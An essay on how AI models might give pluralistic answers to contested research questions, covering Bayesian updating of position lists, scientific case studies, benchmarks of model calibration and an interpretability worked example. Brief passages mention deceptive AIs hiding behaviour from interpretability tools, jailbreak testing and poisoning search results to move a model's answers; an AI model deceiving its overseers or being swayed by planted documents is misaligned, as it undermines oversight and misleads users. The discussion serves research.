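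Consulting an expert panel on every question would be too slow and expensive. A developer could reserve panels for questions that many people ask or that affect health and safety, and use a general rule like Wikipedia's for the rest. In both cases, users should be able to find out from the model which rule it used, whom the developer consulted and when. A cosmologist who distrusts the panel could then ask for a wider list of positions, knowing whose judgement she was setting aside.

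## How should the boundaries change as evidence comes in?

Whoever draws up a list of reasonable positions will have to revise it when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a credence:

*new odds = old odds × Bayes factor*

The odds are the credence divided by one minus the credence. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a hypothesis has a credence of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, and an experiment gives a result that is ten times likelier if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the odds by this Bayes factor of 10 gives 10 to 19, which is a credence of about 0.34. The hypothesis is still probably false, but a list of serious candidates would now be badly incomplete without it.

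Researchers on an open question rarely agree on the starting credence, but they may agree on the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly a result favours the hypothesis. A result with a Bayes factor of 10 raises a sceptic's credence from 0.01 to about 0.09 and a supporter's from 0.30 to about 0.81. A model can help both of them by reporting the Bayes factor, which each can apply to their own starting credence.

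### Rules for entry and exit

Credences change by degrees, so someone has to choose a cut-off for whether a position is on the list. The simplest rule lists a position whenever its credence is at least 5%. Another adds a position when its credence reaches 10% and removes it only when its credence falls below 2%. A third applies the 5% threshold only once a year, in December. The table follows an invented hypothesis for two years under each rule.

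| Month | Bayes factor of new evidence | Credence | Single threshold | Two thresholds | Yearly review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | | 0.04 | off | off | off |
| March | 2 | 0.08 | on | off | off |
| June | 1/2 | 0.04 | off | off | off |
| September | 2 | 0.08 | on | off | off |
| October | 10 | 0.45 | on | on | off |
| December | | 0.45 | on | on | on |
| February | 1/20 | 0.04 | off | on | on |
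| June | 1/4 | 0.01 | off | off | on |
| December | | 0.01 | off | off | off |

Under the single threshold, the hypothesis joins or leaves the list four times, and three of those changes follow weak results. Someone who asked in April would get a different list from someone who asked in July, although the evidence had barely changed. Two thresholds prevent this repeated switching, just as they keep a thermostat from turning the heating on and off every minute.

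But two thresholds make the list depend on history. The hypothesis has a credence of 0.04 in both the first June and the following February, but it is off the list in June and on it in February. This gives established positions an advantage over new ones, so a smaller gap between the thresholds might suit a field that already neglects new ideas.

A yearly review is predictable and leaves time to check whether a result holds up. In the example, though, it delays listing the hypothesis by two months and removing it by six. The best approach is probably to combine two thresholds, a regular review, and an immediate review whenever a result could settle the question.

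None of these rules works well for a hypothesis that is unlikely but worth pursuing. All three exclude it at a credence of 1%. Using two thresholds would keep an already listed hypothesis on the list a little longer, but it makes adding a new hypothesis harder. A yearly review at least gives reviewers a chance to consider more than credence.

It would be better to keep a second list, of hypotheses worth testing, with its own rule for removing them. A hypothesis would leave that list when nobody can think of an informative and affordable test, or when enough people are already running the tests. A failed experiment might lower the credence in a hypothesis from 2% to 1% even though nobody has run the best test of it yet.

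### Continental drift and cold fusion

Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades, until new kinds of evidence appeared. In the 1950s, magnetism preserved in old rocks suggested that the continents had moved relative to each other. In 1963, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained stripes of alternating magnetism on the sea floor as the result of crust spreading outwards from underwater ridges. By the end of the 1960s, most earth scientists accepted that continents move.

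Suppose a geologist in 1950 gave continental drift a credence of 1%. Two independent findings, each ten times more likely if continents move than if they don't, would have raised that to about 50%, and any of the three rules would then have admitted the theory fairly quickly. The rules would not have helped the theory in the 1930s. A theory that nobody lists attracts few researchers, who find little evidence, so its credence stays low. A rule about credence works only if somebody is looking for the evidence, and this is a strong reason to have the second list.

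Cold fusion moved in the opposite direction. On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at around room temperature. Their main evidence was that the jar produced more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could explain. One serious objection was that ordinary fusion at that rate should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby.

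A few laboratories soon reported similar results but later withdrew some of them. Many other laboratories found nothing. In November 1989 a panel advising the US Department of Energy judged the evidence unconvincing. It opposed a special research programme but was open to modest funding for focused experiments.

If a failed replication is twice as likely when an effect is not real as when it is, ten independent failures divide the odds that the effect is real by about a thousand. Supporters of cold fusion replied that the failed attempts had used unsuitable palladium or had not packed enough heavy hydrogen into it. If they were right, failures would have been likely whether or not the effect was real, and each would have had a Bayes factor close to 1. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about how much a failure should count, and a pluralistic answer could have explained that.

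A single threshold might have put cold fusion on the list in the spring of 1989 and taken it off by the autumn. A December review would have missed the episode. That would have spared users a false hope, but a chemist who asked in April would have found nothing about a claim that everyone in the field was discussing. The most useful answer then would have described cold fusion as a new claim that nobody had reliably repeated, and mentioned that the expected neutrons were missing.

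In 2019 a group funded by Google reported that it had found no sign of the effect in several years of careful experiments. Its members had evidently thought the effect was worth testing again, even though they were unlikely to find it.

In the 1930s, many scientists gave continental drift low credence largely because nobody had yet found decisive evidence either way, whereas they gave cold fusion low credence after many failed tests. A list of excluded positions should record this difference, because testing an untested hypothesis is usually a better use of a researcher's time than retesting one that has failed repeatedly.

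### The exponent that most researchers expected to be 2

A proof can settle some questions. The textbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about *n*³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written *ω*, is the lowest power of *n* that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has *n*² numbers to write down. *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) and *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describe how the range of possible values for *ω* shrank.

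| Date | Who narrowed the range | Possible values of *ω* |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Volker Strassen | 2 to 2.81 |
| 1981 | Arnold Schönhage | 2 to 2.522 |
| October 2020 | Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams | 2 to 2.3728596 |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI | 2 to 2.258 |
| October 2, 2026 | OpenAI | 2 to 2.25 |
| November 24, 2026 | OpenAI | exactly 2.25, or 9/4 |

Before the proof, most experts thought the answer was 2, as IFLScience reported. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in it over the decades. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had none for a higher value either.

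Some of the confidence was aesthetic. Chris Umans of Caltech told Quanta Magazine that it was hard to separate scientific thinking from wishful thinking, and that he wanted the exponent to be 2 "because it's beautiful". But Strassen, who started this line of research, answered "no, no, no, no, no" when Vassilevska Williams asked him whether 2 was achievable.

An assistant that drew its answers from expert opinion in the summer of 2026 would therefore usually have said 2, and been wrong. An assistant that reported the distribution would have accurately said that most experts expected 2, some doubted it, and nobody had proved either view. An Overton-pluralistic answer would have listed "exactly 2" and "something above 2", but probably wouldn't have mentioned 9/4, because no camp seems to have favoured that number. Sometimes the right answer is one that nobody has proposed, so a list of existing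 positions should leave room for it.

Updating correctly would not have led the experts to the right answer either. Suppose a researcher gave *ω* = 2 a credence of 80% in the summer and spread the other 20% evenly between 2 and 2.371, roughly the best upper limit at the time. The October result ruled out everything above 2.25, about a third of that range, so the researcher's credence in 2 should have risen to about 86%, seven weeks before the proof that *ω* > 2. A pluralistic answer that still included "above 2" would have been more useful than one that dropped it because the credence in 2 had risen.

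Other mathematicians soon confirmed and extended the October result. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves it for every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules of arithmetic, including division. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) shows how to construct the algorithms, which OpenAI's argument had not done. The November proof then closed the range by raising its lower end to 9/4. According to Maier, it shows that any method with an exponent below 9/4 would let someone shrink certain networks, which check a list for repeated entries, below the minimum size established by another theorem.

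In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, an answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it. OpenAI wrote the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports independently rebuilding the proof and running it through two separate checking programs, both of which accepted it. The view that ω is above 2, previously a reasonable minority position, is now known to be true, and the view that it is exactly 2 is now an error.

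However, the popularity test in the same definition could keep "exactly 2" in the window for years, since many researchers and textbooks will take time to catch up. A proof should override that test immediately, without waiting for a review.

A developer should apply this only to the exact statement the computer checked. OpenAI's manuscript also gives a minimum number of multiplications for each matrix size, which the Lean version does not cover. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean version. So a model could call the exponent correct and describe the minimum for each size as strongly supported until someone formalises it too.

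### When experts are slow to change

The experts who expected 2 did not yet have the decisive evidence. Experts can also be slow to respond to ideas that are already available. The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compared these scientists' 3,076 small subfields with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died. They defined subfields with an algorithm that groups articles by topic, without using citation or collaboration data.

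After a star's death, articles by the star's past collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while articles by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Both effects grew with time, and after about five years the newcomers' extra articles fully offset the collaborators' decline. The newcomers mostly came from other fields rather than from the star's established competitors, and they drew on different and more recent work. Their extra articles were also unusually likely to become highly cited.

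A scientist's death brings no new evidence about biology, so if outsiders with useful ideas enter a subfield just after its leader dies, something other than the evidence had probably been keeping them out. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that leaders had used their own power over grants or journals to block outsiders. They think outsiders were reluctant to challenge an eminent figure. Outsiders' contributions also seemed to rise less where the leader's collaborators held influential positions, though this was not always statistically significant.

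This is only indirect evidence that expert opinion lags, because the study counted articles and grants without asking anyone what they believed. It also covered only the life sciences. The few earlier tests of whether established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices had found little evidence that they do. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their articles in the star's subfield partly replaced work they would have done elsewhere.

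A list based on a subfield's recent papers or its current specialists may leave out ideas that outsiders would bring if they felt welcome. Consulting a few people from neighbouring fields at each review would be an easy way to find some of these ideas.

### Can a model judge the new evidence itself?

A model that moved positions in and out of the boundaries by itself could react within hours of a new result, but to do this well it would need to judge how strong evidence is. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with EDB-Bio, a benchmark built from real data on cancer drugs, gene editing and human genetics. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that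 the hypothesis is true. These results exclude the experiment that directly tested the hypothesis.

Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would rank the true one higher about three times in four, but their probabilities were poor. Igoe and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and neither model did significantly better. Half the hypotheses were true, but the models' probabilities averaged below 50%. Telling the models to start from 50% improved this modestly but made their rankings worse.

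The models also overreacted. On average they updated in the right direction, but by more than the outcomes justified. Igoe and colleagues summarise this with a slope, *β*, which is 1 if the updates are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. A small open model, Qwen3, had a *β* of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first, and the two leading models fell somewhere between that and 0.89. A model with a *β* of 0.5, for example, would treat a single result with a Bayes factor of 10 as if the factor were 100, and would raise the probability of the hypothesis at the start of this section from 0.05 to 0.84 instead of 0.34.

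Training can fix much of this. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 to give honest probabilities, and one reached a *β* of 0.89. Another had the best Brier score, 0.177, but still overreacted, with a *β* of 0.41, so a developer would have to check both measures. When they trained a version on two of the subjects and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on a sensible scale, but it became much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Real disputes are also messier than these summaries of experiments, each of which has a yes-or-no answer.

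The benchmark is also useful for the second list, because a model can calculate which experiment would probably reduce its uncertainty most. The first experiment chosen this way with one of the trained models yielded about 2.5 times as much information as one that a leading model picked when simply asked. A similar calculation might show which unlikely hypotheses still have a cheap and informative test.

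Models respond strongly to arguments as well as data. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) gave five models arguments about 107 disputed issues, such as school uniforms and whether to take down historic statues, and asked each model to choose a side. It tested four other models on only the ten issues that most divided the first five. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose each side of the statue question equally often when it read no arguments. It favoured removal every time when it read only arguments for removal, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when it read only arguments against.

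Adding one argument could greatly change a model's answers. Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, when given only arguments against it. When Triedman and Shmatikov added a single argument in favour, it opposed the law in 6.7% of its answers. On some other issues, the arguments had no effect or moved a model slightly away from the side they supported.

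These were mostly matters of opinion, where changing sides is not a mistake, and the models are now old. But if current models respond similarly to scientific arguments, an assistant that searches the web could move a boundary because of whichever article it happened to read first. Anyone who can get documents into its search results could move the boundary deliberately.

A model without a search tool has the opposite problem, because it can't see evidence published after its training cutoff. Developers release a model months after that date, and people may use it for a year or more after its release. A model whose training data ended in August 2026 will still give 2 in December as the value of *ω* that most experts expect. A later cutoff only partly helps, because there is far more old text than new text on most subjects. If a thousand documents give *ω* as probably 2 and fifty give it as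 9/4, a model that answered in proportion to those counts would still answer 2 about 95% of the time.

For now, a model should probably report new evidence without changing the list itself. It could give the list and the date of its last review, then mention any important result it has found since and roughly how strong it is. It could also send such results to whoever maintains the list, which would speed up reviews without letting one persuasive article decide them.

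### When the model influences the field

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) pointed out in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* that Overton windows shift and that AI systems might help to shift them. They wrote mainly about people's preferences, and warned that a group may be easier to satisfy when its members want similar things, which could give an AI system an incentive to make them more alike. If a developer rewards an assistant for covering every position in a field, the assistant has a similar incentive to make researchers agree, because it would then have fewer positions to cover.

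Klassen and colleagues propose "temporal pluralism", in which a system reflects different people's values at different times. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. A series of dinners can be fair even if no single dinner can suit everyone. Someone could judge its fairness only at the end, at regular intervals such as every ten restaurants, or after every meal.

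Taking turns works better for choosing restaurants than for choosing theories. An assistant that endorsed constant dark energy in March and varying dark energy in April would only confuse people, although turns could work for sharing telescope time. The choice of when to evaluate applies more easily to research questions. Checking a list of positions every year takes much less work than checking every answer against the latest evidence, but the yearly check can miss months in which the list was wrong.

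The tests also need dates. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who take up this proposal, add that a scoring scheme that is pluralistic for one group of evaluators may not be pluralistic for another. For research questions, the scheme can also go out of date. If a benchmark from early 2026 listed "exactly 2" and "above 2" as the reasonable values of *ω*, a model that now gave only the correct answer would get a coverage of 0.5.

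A toy model shows how an assistant could change a field with no bad intentions on anyone's part. Suppose 60% of researchers favour theory A and 40% favour theory B, and no new evidence ever arrives. Each year the assistant observes the current split but exaggerates it, reporting

*q = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)*

where *p* is the real share who favour A. It therefore reports the 60% majority as 69%. Each year a random fifth of the researchers adopt the assistant's split, so that 69% of them end up favouring A in the first year, and everyone else keeps their view. The new share is

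*0.8p + 0.2q*

| Year | Researchers who favour A | Share the assistant reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 69% |
| 1 | 62% | 72% |
| 5 | 72% | 87% |
| 10 | 86% | 97% |

If the assistant reported the split accurately, the majority would stay at 60%. The growth comes entirely from the exaggeration, which the assistant applies again each year to a majority it has already enlarged. An outdated assistant that kept reporting 69% every year would do less harm, because the majority would reach only about 68% after ten years. Frequent updates are useful when they bring in new evidence, but they can increase the distortion when they bring in opinions the assistant helped to form.

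Real researchers would be less passive than this. The direction of the error is also uncertain, because some models describe opinion as more evenly divided than it is. This error would slowly push the field towards an even split, again without evidence.

In the toy model, theory B's support falls to 14% by the tenth year. If positions needed support from at least 15% of researchers to stay on the list, B would drop off, and reviewers relying on yearly polls would approve the change. But agreement that comes from the assistant is equally likely whichever theory is true, so it has a Bayes factor of 1 and should not change anyone's credence. Pollsters could ask respondents how much they relied on an AI model in forming their view. Reviewers could also refuse to remove any position unless they can name the evidence against it.

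## What would a pluralistic answer to a question in AI alignment research look like?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of them work on mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. They disagree about whether individual neurons are a good unit for understanding what a network computes. This question is a demanding test for a pluralistic answer because the evidence on it changed a lot in the autumn of 2026 and nobody seems to have polled the field about it.

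### Why researchers moved away from neurons

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Much of what the layers add comes from blocks called MLPs, whose hidden units are the neurons. Neuron *i* computes a single number, its activation *aᵢ*, and multiplies it by a fixed list of numbers *wᵢ*. The whole block adds

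*Σ aᵢ · wᵢ*

Many neurons in a neural network respond to things that seem unrelated. In a well-known case from an image-recognition network, a single neuron fired for pictures of cats' faces and also for pictures of car fronts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, researchers could largely read off what the network was doing.

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the leading explanation. A network that needs more concepts than it has neurons can represent each one as a direction, meaning a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes this as a bigger AI inside every AI. In one toy network, five concepts had to pass through two units. When the concepts were rarely active, the network spaced their directions evenly, like the corners of a pentagon.

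Suppose only concept 1 is active. Its own direction gives a reading of 1, its two neighbours give 0.31 (the cosine of 72°), and the other two give −0.81. If the network subtracts 0.31 and sets negative readings to zero, only concept 1 is left. But if concepts 1 and 3 are active together, each gives 0.19, and concept 2, which lies between them, gives 0.62. After the same subtraction, only concept 2 is left, even though it isn't active. So the trick works well only when concepts rarely occur together. It also makes each unit hard to interpret, because it responds to at least four of the five concepts.

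Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls how poorly neurons scored for interpretability that year. The median neuron in Anthropic's small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, and a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

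Many researchers therefore turned to learned features. They train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations *x* as

*x ≈ b + Σ fⱼ · dⱼ*

Here *b* is a constant, each *dⱼ* is a learned direction and *fⱼ* is its strength. There are many more directions than neurons, but training pushes most strengths to zero, so each activation can be described by a short list of features that people can try to name.

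The drawback is that the researcher is now studying an imperfect copy. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually made it predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that autoencoders could probably still be useful.

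### The case for neurons in 2026

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that a model's neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so an explanation needs no more neurons than features. The paper used this result to trace circuits, the chains of parts that produce a given output, directly in neurons.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls these its two poles. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many jobs that look unrelated developed from one another. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

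Cammarata also rejects some of the original evidence for superposition, including a circuit found with Chris Olah in 2019 in which an image model seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that information back out, so nothing was hidden there. Almost none of the neurons in the same model's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were easy to interpret in a version with modern design improvements and the same size and training data.

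The 90% figure is rough, as Cammarata admits. It depends on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported firmer numbers in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, from another Qwen model, a "mixture of experts" that sends each token to only a few of its many blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, from which a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. That test is fairly easy, because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues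 accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Anthropic's evidence came two weeks later and measures something different. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the Gospel of John. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but it adds "John" in both cases. The finding is therefore compatible with the old observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, and it doesn't confirm the 90%.

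### Replies to the new evidence

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives the most detailed reply, with measurements of 23 open models. With the same 2.9% rise in error allowed, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The paper does not test the claim about jobs, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately, but even if every neuron had a clear label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand one token.

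testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results may depend on the texts used. Safety researchers care most about unusual situations, so the post proposes testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, on patterns a model must learn from the prompt, and on "jailbreaks" that try to get around its safeguards.

Two other researchers reject part of what both camps assume. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, doubts that directions reliably correspond to concepts. Hewitt trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how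 strongly it was applied. This is a difficulty for both learned features and neurons, since a neuron also adds one fixed direction at varying strength.

### Three sample answers

The three answers below are illustrations, not the output of any model. The user is a new researcher who asks whether individual neurons are a good unit for understanding what a neural network computes. An Overton-pluralistic answer might read:

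> Researchers disagree, partly about the facts and partly about what counts as one concept. Four positions deserve attention, though their support is unequal. The first is that neurons are a good unit in current language models. The best evidence is that short descriptions predict much of what strongly active neurons do, as Tigges and colleagues found, and teams at Goodfire and Anthropic have also published results in its favour. It would be weakened if the descriptions failed on jailbreaks, or if independent labellers found far fewer neurons with one main function. I think it is likely for the models tested so far, and worth pursuing because neurons need no extra training. The second position is that learned features are better because neurons mix concepts. Mixing can be useful in toy networks, and most neurons in one small early language model looked unreadable. Much of the field took this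 view from 2023, but I know of no count of its supporters today. It would be weakened if features did no better than neurons in direct comparisons, which Arora and colleagues have already found for sparsity. I think it is worth pursuing, but less likely than it seemed in 2025. The third position, which is compatible with the first, is that concepts overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The main evidence is an argument about interference by Linsefors, the only supporter I can name. Clear cases of packing inside MLP neurons would count against it. I think it is plausible and worth testing. The fourth position is that neither neurons nor directions are safe to rely on. Hewitt, the only supporter I can name, made one direction serve four functions. This view would be weakened if directions had predictable effects at every strength and in combination. I think the warning is worth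 pursuing, but I make no judgement on how likely it is to be right.

The list may not have full coverage. Tigges and colleagues mention clusters of neurons as another possible unit, and Linsefors draws on a Goodfire method that breaks up the model's parameters instead of its activations. If specialists thought both belonged in the window, the answer's coverage would be four out of six, or 0.67, and its validity would be 1.

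The other two answers need shares, and these are invented. Suppose that 40 interpretability researchers, out of 100 invited, had chosen between the four positions, with 18 for neurons, 10 for learned features, 8 for the mixed view and 4 for neither. With a sampled answer, one user in four would read:

> No. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so its neurons mix unrelated concepts. A better approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on its activations and study the features it learns.

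An answer that reports the shares might read:

> In a November 2026 poll of interpretability researchers (invented for this example), 40 of the 100 people invited replied. Of those, 45% thought neurons were the best unit of analysis, 25% preferred learned features, 20% thought concepts overlap only in the residual stream, and 10% trusted neither neurons nor directions. Respondents chose the view they thought most likely to be right, not the one they thought most worth working on.

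A real model could not honestly give the last answer today, because no such poll seems to exist.

### What a new researcher would do with each answer

The researcher who got the sampled answer would probably spend some weeks training autoencoders without knowing that the need for them is disputed. A colleague whose answer gave the first position might study neurons without knowing the objections to that approach. Researchers as a group would cover several approaches, but neither of these two could explain the choice to a supervisor.

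The shares would show them which views are popular, but not how many people are working on each approach. A researcher might avoid working on neurons because 45% makes the area sound crowded, even if most of those 18 people were working on something else.

The Overton answer includes the evidence that would count against each position, so researchers can use it to design experiments. Running existing neuron descriptions on jailbreaks looks like a good first project because it needs no new autoencoder and either result would be informative.

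The answer would be better still if it took the researcher's purpose into account. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. It also reports that steering a model's behaviour with neurons works about as well as using trained methods. Someone who has labelled examples and wants a detector should therefore probably train a classifier, whichever theory is right.

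If the new researcher is really asking what to work on, the Overton window should also include the view that this line of research is a poor choice. In a thread on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Buck Shlegeris argues that mechanistic interpretability was probably bad for AI safety overall, because the people doing it could have worked on other things. That view wouldn't belong in an answer about what neurons compute.

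### The same answer in 2025

In mid-2025, an Overton answer would have started with superposition and learned features, and included Bushnaq's complaint about reconstruction. It could still have listed neurons as worth pursuing, since Tigges and colleagues cite several studies from 2021 onwards that kept investigating them. A sampled answer would presumably have recommended neurons very rarely, and a report of expert shares would have made them look hopeless.

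The evidence since then justifies moving neurons up the list but not removing learned features, at least if the bar for staying on the list is lower than the bar for joining it. There are also fewer independent results than publications. Cammarata is a co-author of the paper by Tigges and colleagues, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, has an obvious interest in good news about interpretability. This makes the results from Anthropic and from Arora and colleagues more important.

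### What surveys of alignment researchers can supply

A few surveys have asked alignment researchers about research directions, but none of the following asks about neurons.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Closest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, December 2024 to March 2025 | 53 researchers | 10.3% | Importance and tractability of "feature and circuit analysis" |
| CaML, panel | 14 researchers | Not reported | Whether deceptive AIs can hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools |
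| CaML, open online polls | 1,444 votes over 15 polls | None, since anyone could vote | The same |

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security research from 1 to 5, and 53 responded. (They give the response rate as 10.6%, but 53 out of 515 is 10.3%.) Respondents rated only areas they knew, so each area received very few ratings, and 29 of the 105 areas had too few to analyse.

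Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, with an average of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Only two sets of seven ratings fit those figures: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. Either way, most of them thought the area important, and the other two or three rated it 1 or 2. If one person had given a 5 instead of a 1, the average would have been 4.0. The area had the second-highest disagreement in the survey, while "validating and applying interpretability methods" was among the areas with the most agreement, with an average importance of 4.38 from eight people.

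These ratings measure what is worth funding. Importance meant how much the work would reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and tractability meant how much $10 million could achieve in two years. A researcher could be sure that neurons are the right unit and still rate the area low on both.

CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking* shows how much the choice of respondents matters. CaML, a group that works on making AI systems compassionate, found that 84% of community voters thought deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while its panel was nearly neutral, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. But a commenter objected that about five of the 14 panellists seemed to be mainly animal welfare or digital sentience researchers, and CaML conceded that the panel leaned towards its own interests. O'Brien and colleagues chose respondents differently,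 starting with researchers whose papers they had picked as examples of each area. That favours people who have already published on established topics.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally don't think current research agendas cover the space of plausible approaches well. If they are right, even a perfect survey of current views would leave some good positions out.

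Low response rates add a further uncertainty, which is easy to calculate. If a fraction *r* of those invited reply and a share *s* of them hold a view, the share among everyone invited lies between

*rs* and *rs + 1 − r*

In the invented poll, *r* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.45, so support for neurons among the 100 people invited could be anywhere from 18% to 78%. With a response rate of 10.3%, the range would be 5% to 94%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but only a higher response rate or information about the people who didn't reply can rule that out.

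### A small field with few employers

Even a survey that every researcher answered could mislead, because a few organisations employ many of them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year from breaking models down into interpretable components to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Suppose 15 of 40 respondents worked for one such employer, and ten of them stopped favouring an approach after the employer changed its priorities. Support for that approach could drop by 25 percentage points with no new evidence about neural networks.

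Funding can move opinion in the same way. Braun thinks job and funding incentives work against ambitious research. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major funders of AI safety have much of their wealth invested in AI, so a fall in the value of AI companies could shrink several research programmes at once.

Respondents may also withhold their real views. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* remembers feeling uneasy about giving genuine probabilities in a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers. Anonymity protects respondents less in a field where an employer, a speciality and years of experience might identify one person.

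A useful survey on the neuron question would first publish a list of who counts as an interpretability researcher and why, so that others could recalculate the results with a different list. It would ask for each person's credences, and separately what they would fund and what they are working on now. It would also have to define "good unit", for instance as one that predicts a model's behaviour on unfamiliar text. Respondents could give their broad type of employer, and the organisers could publish breakdowns only for categories large enough to keep individuals anonymous. Repeating the survey every year would show whether opinion followed new results or changes in hiring.

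The Overton answer doesn't need most of this. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* mapped research agendas by going through every alignment paper on arXiv, all the posts on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, spending about two hours on each entry. A similar review could list the positions on neurons and the evidence for each, though it would count publications rather than beliefs. The answer most needs a direct comparison in which independent labellers judge neurons and learned features from the same models on the same texts, without knowing which is which.
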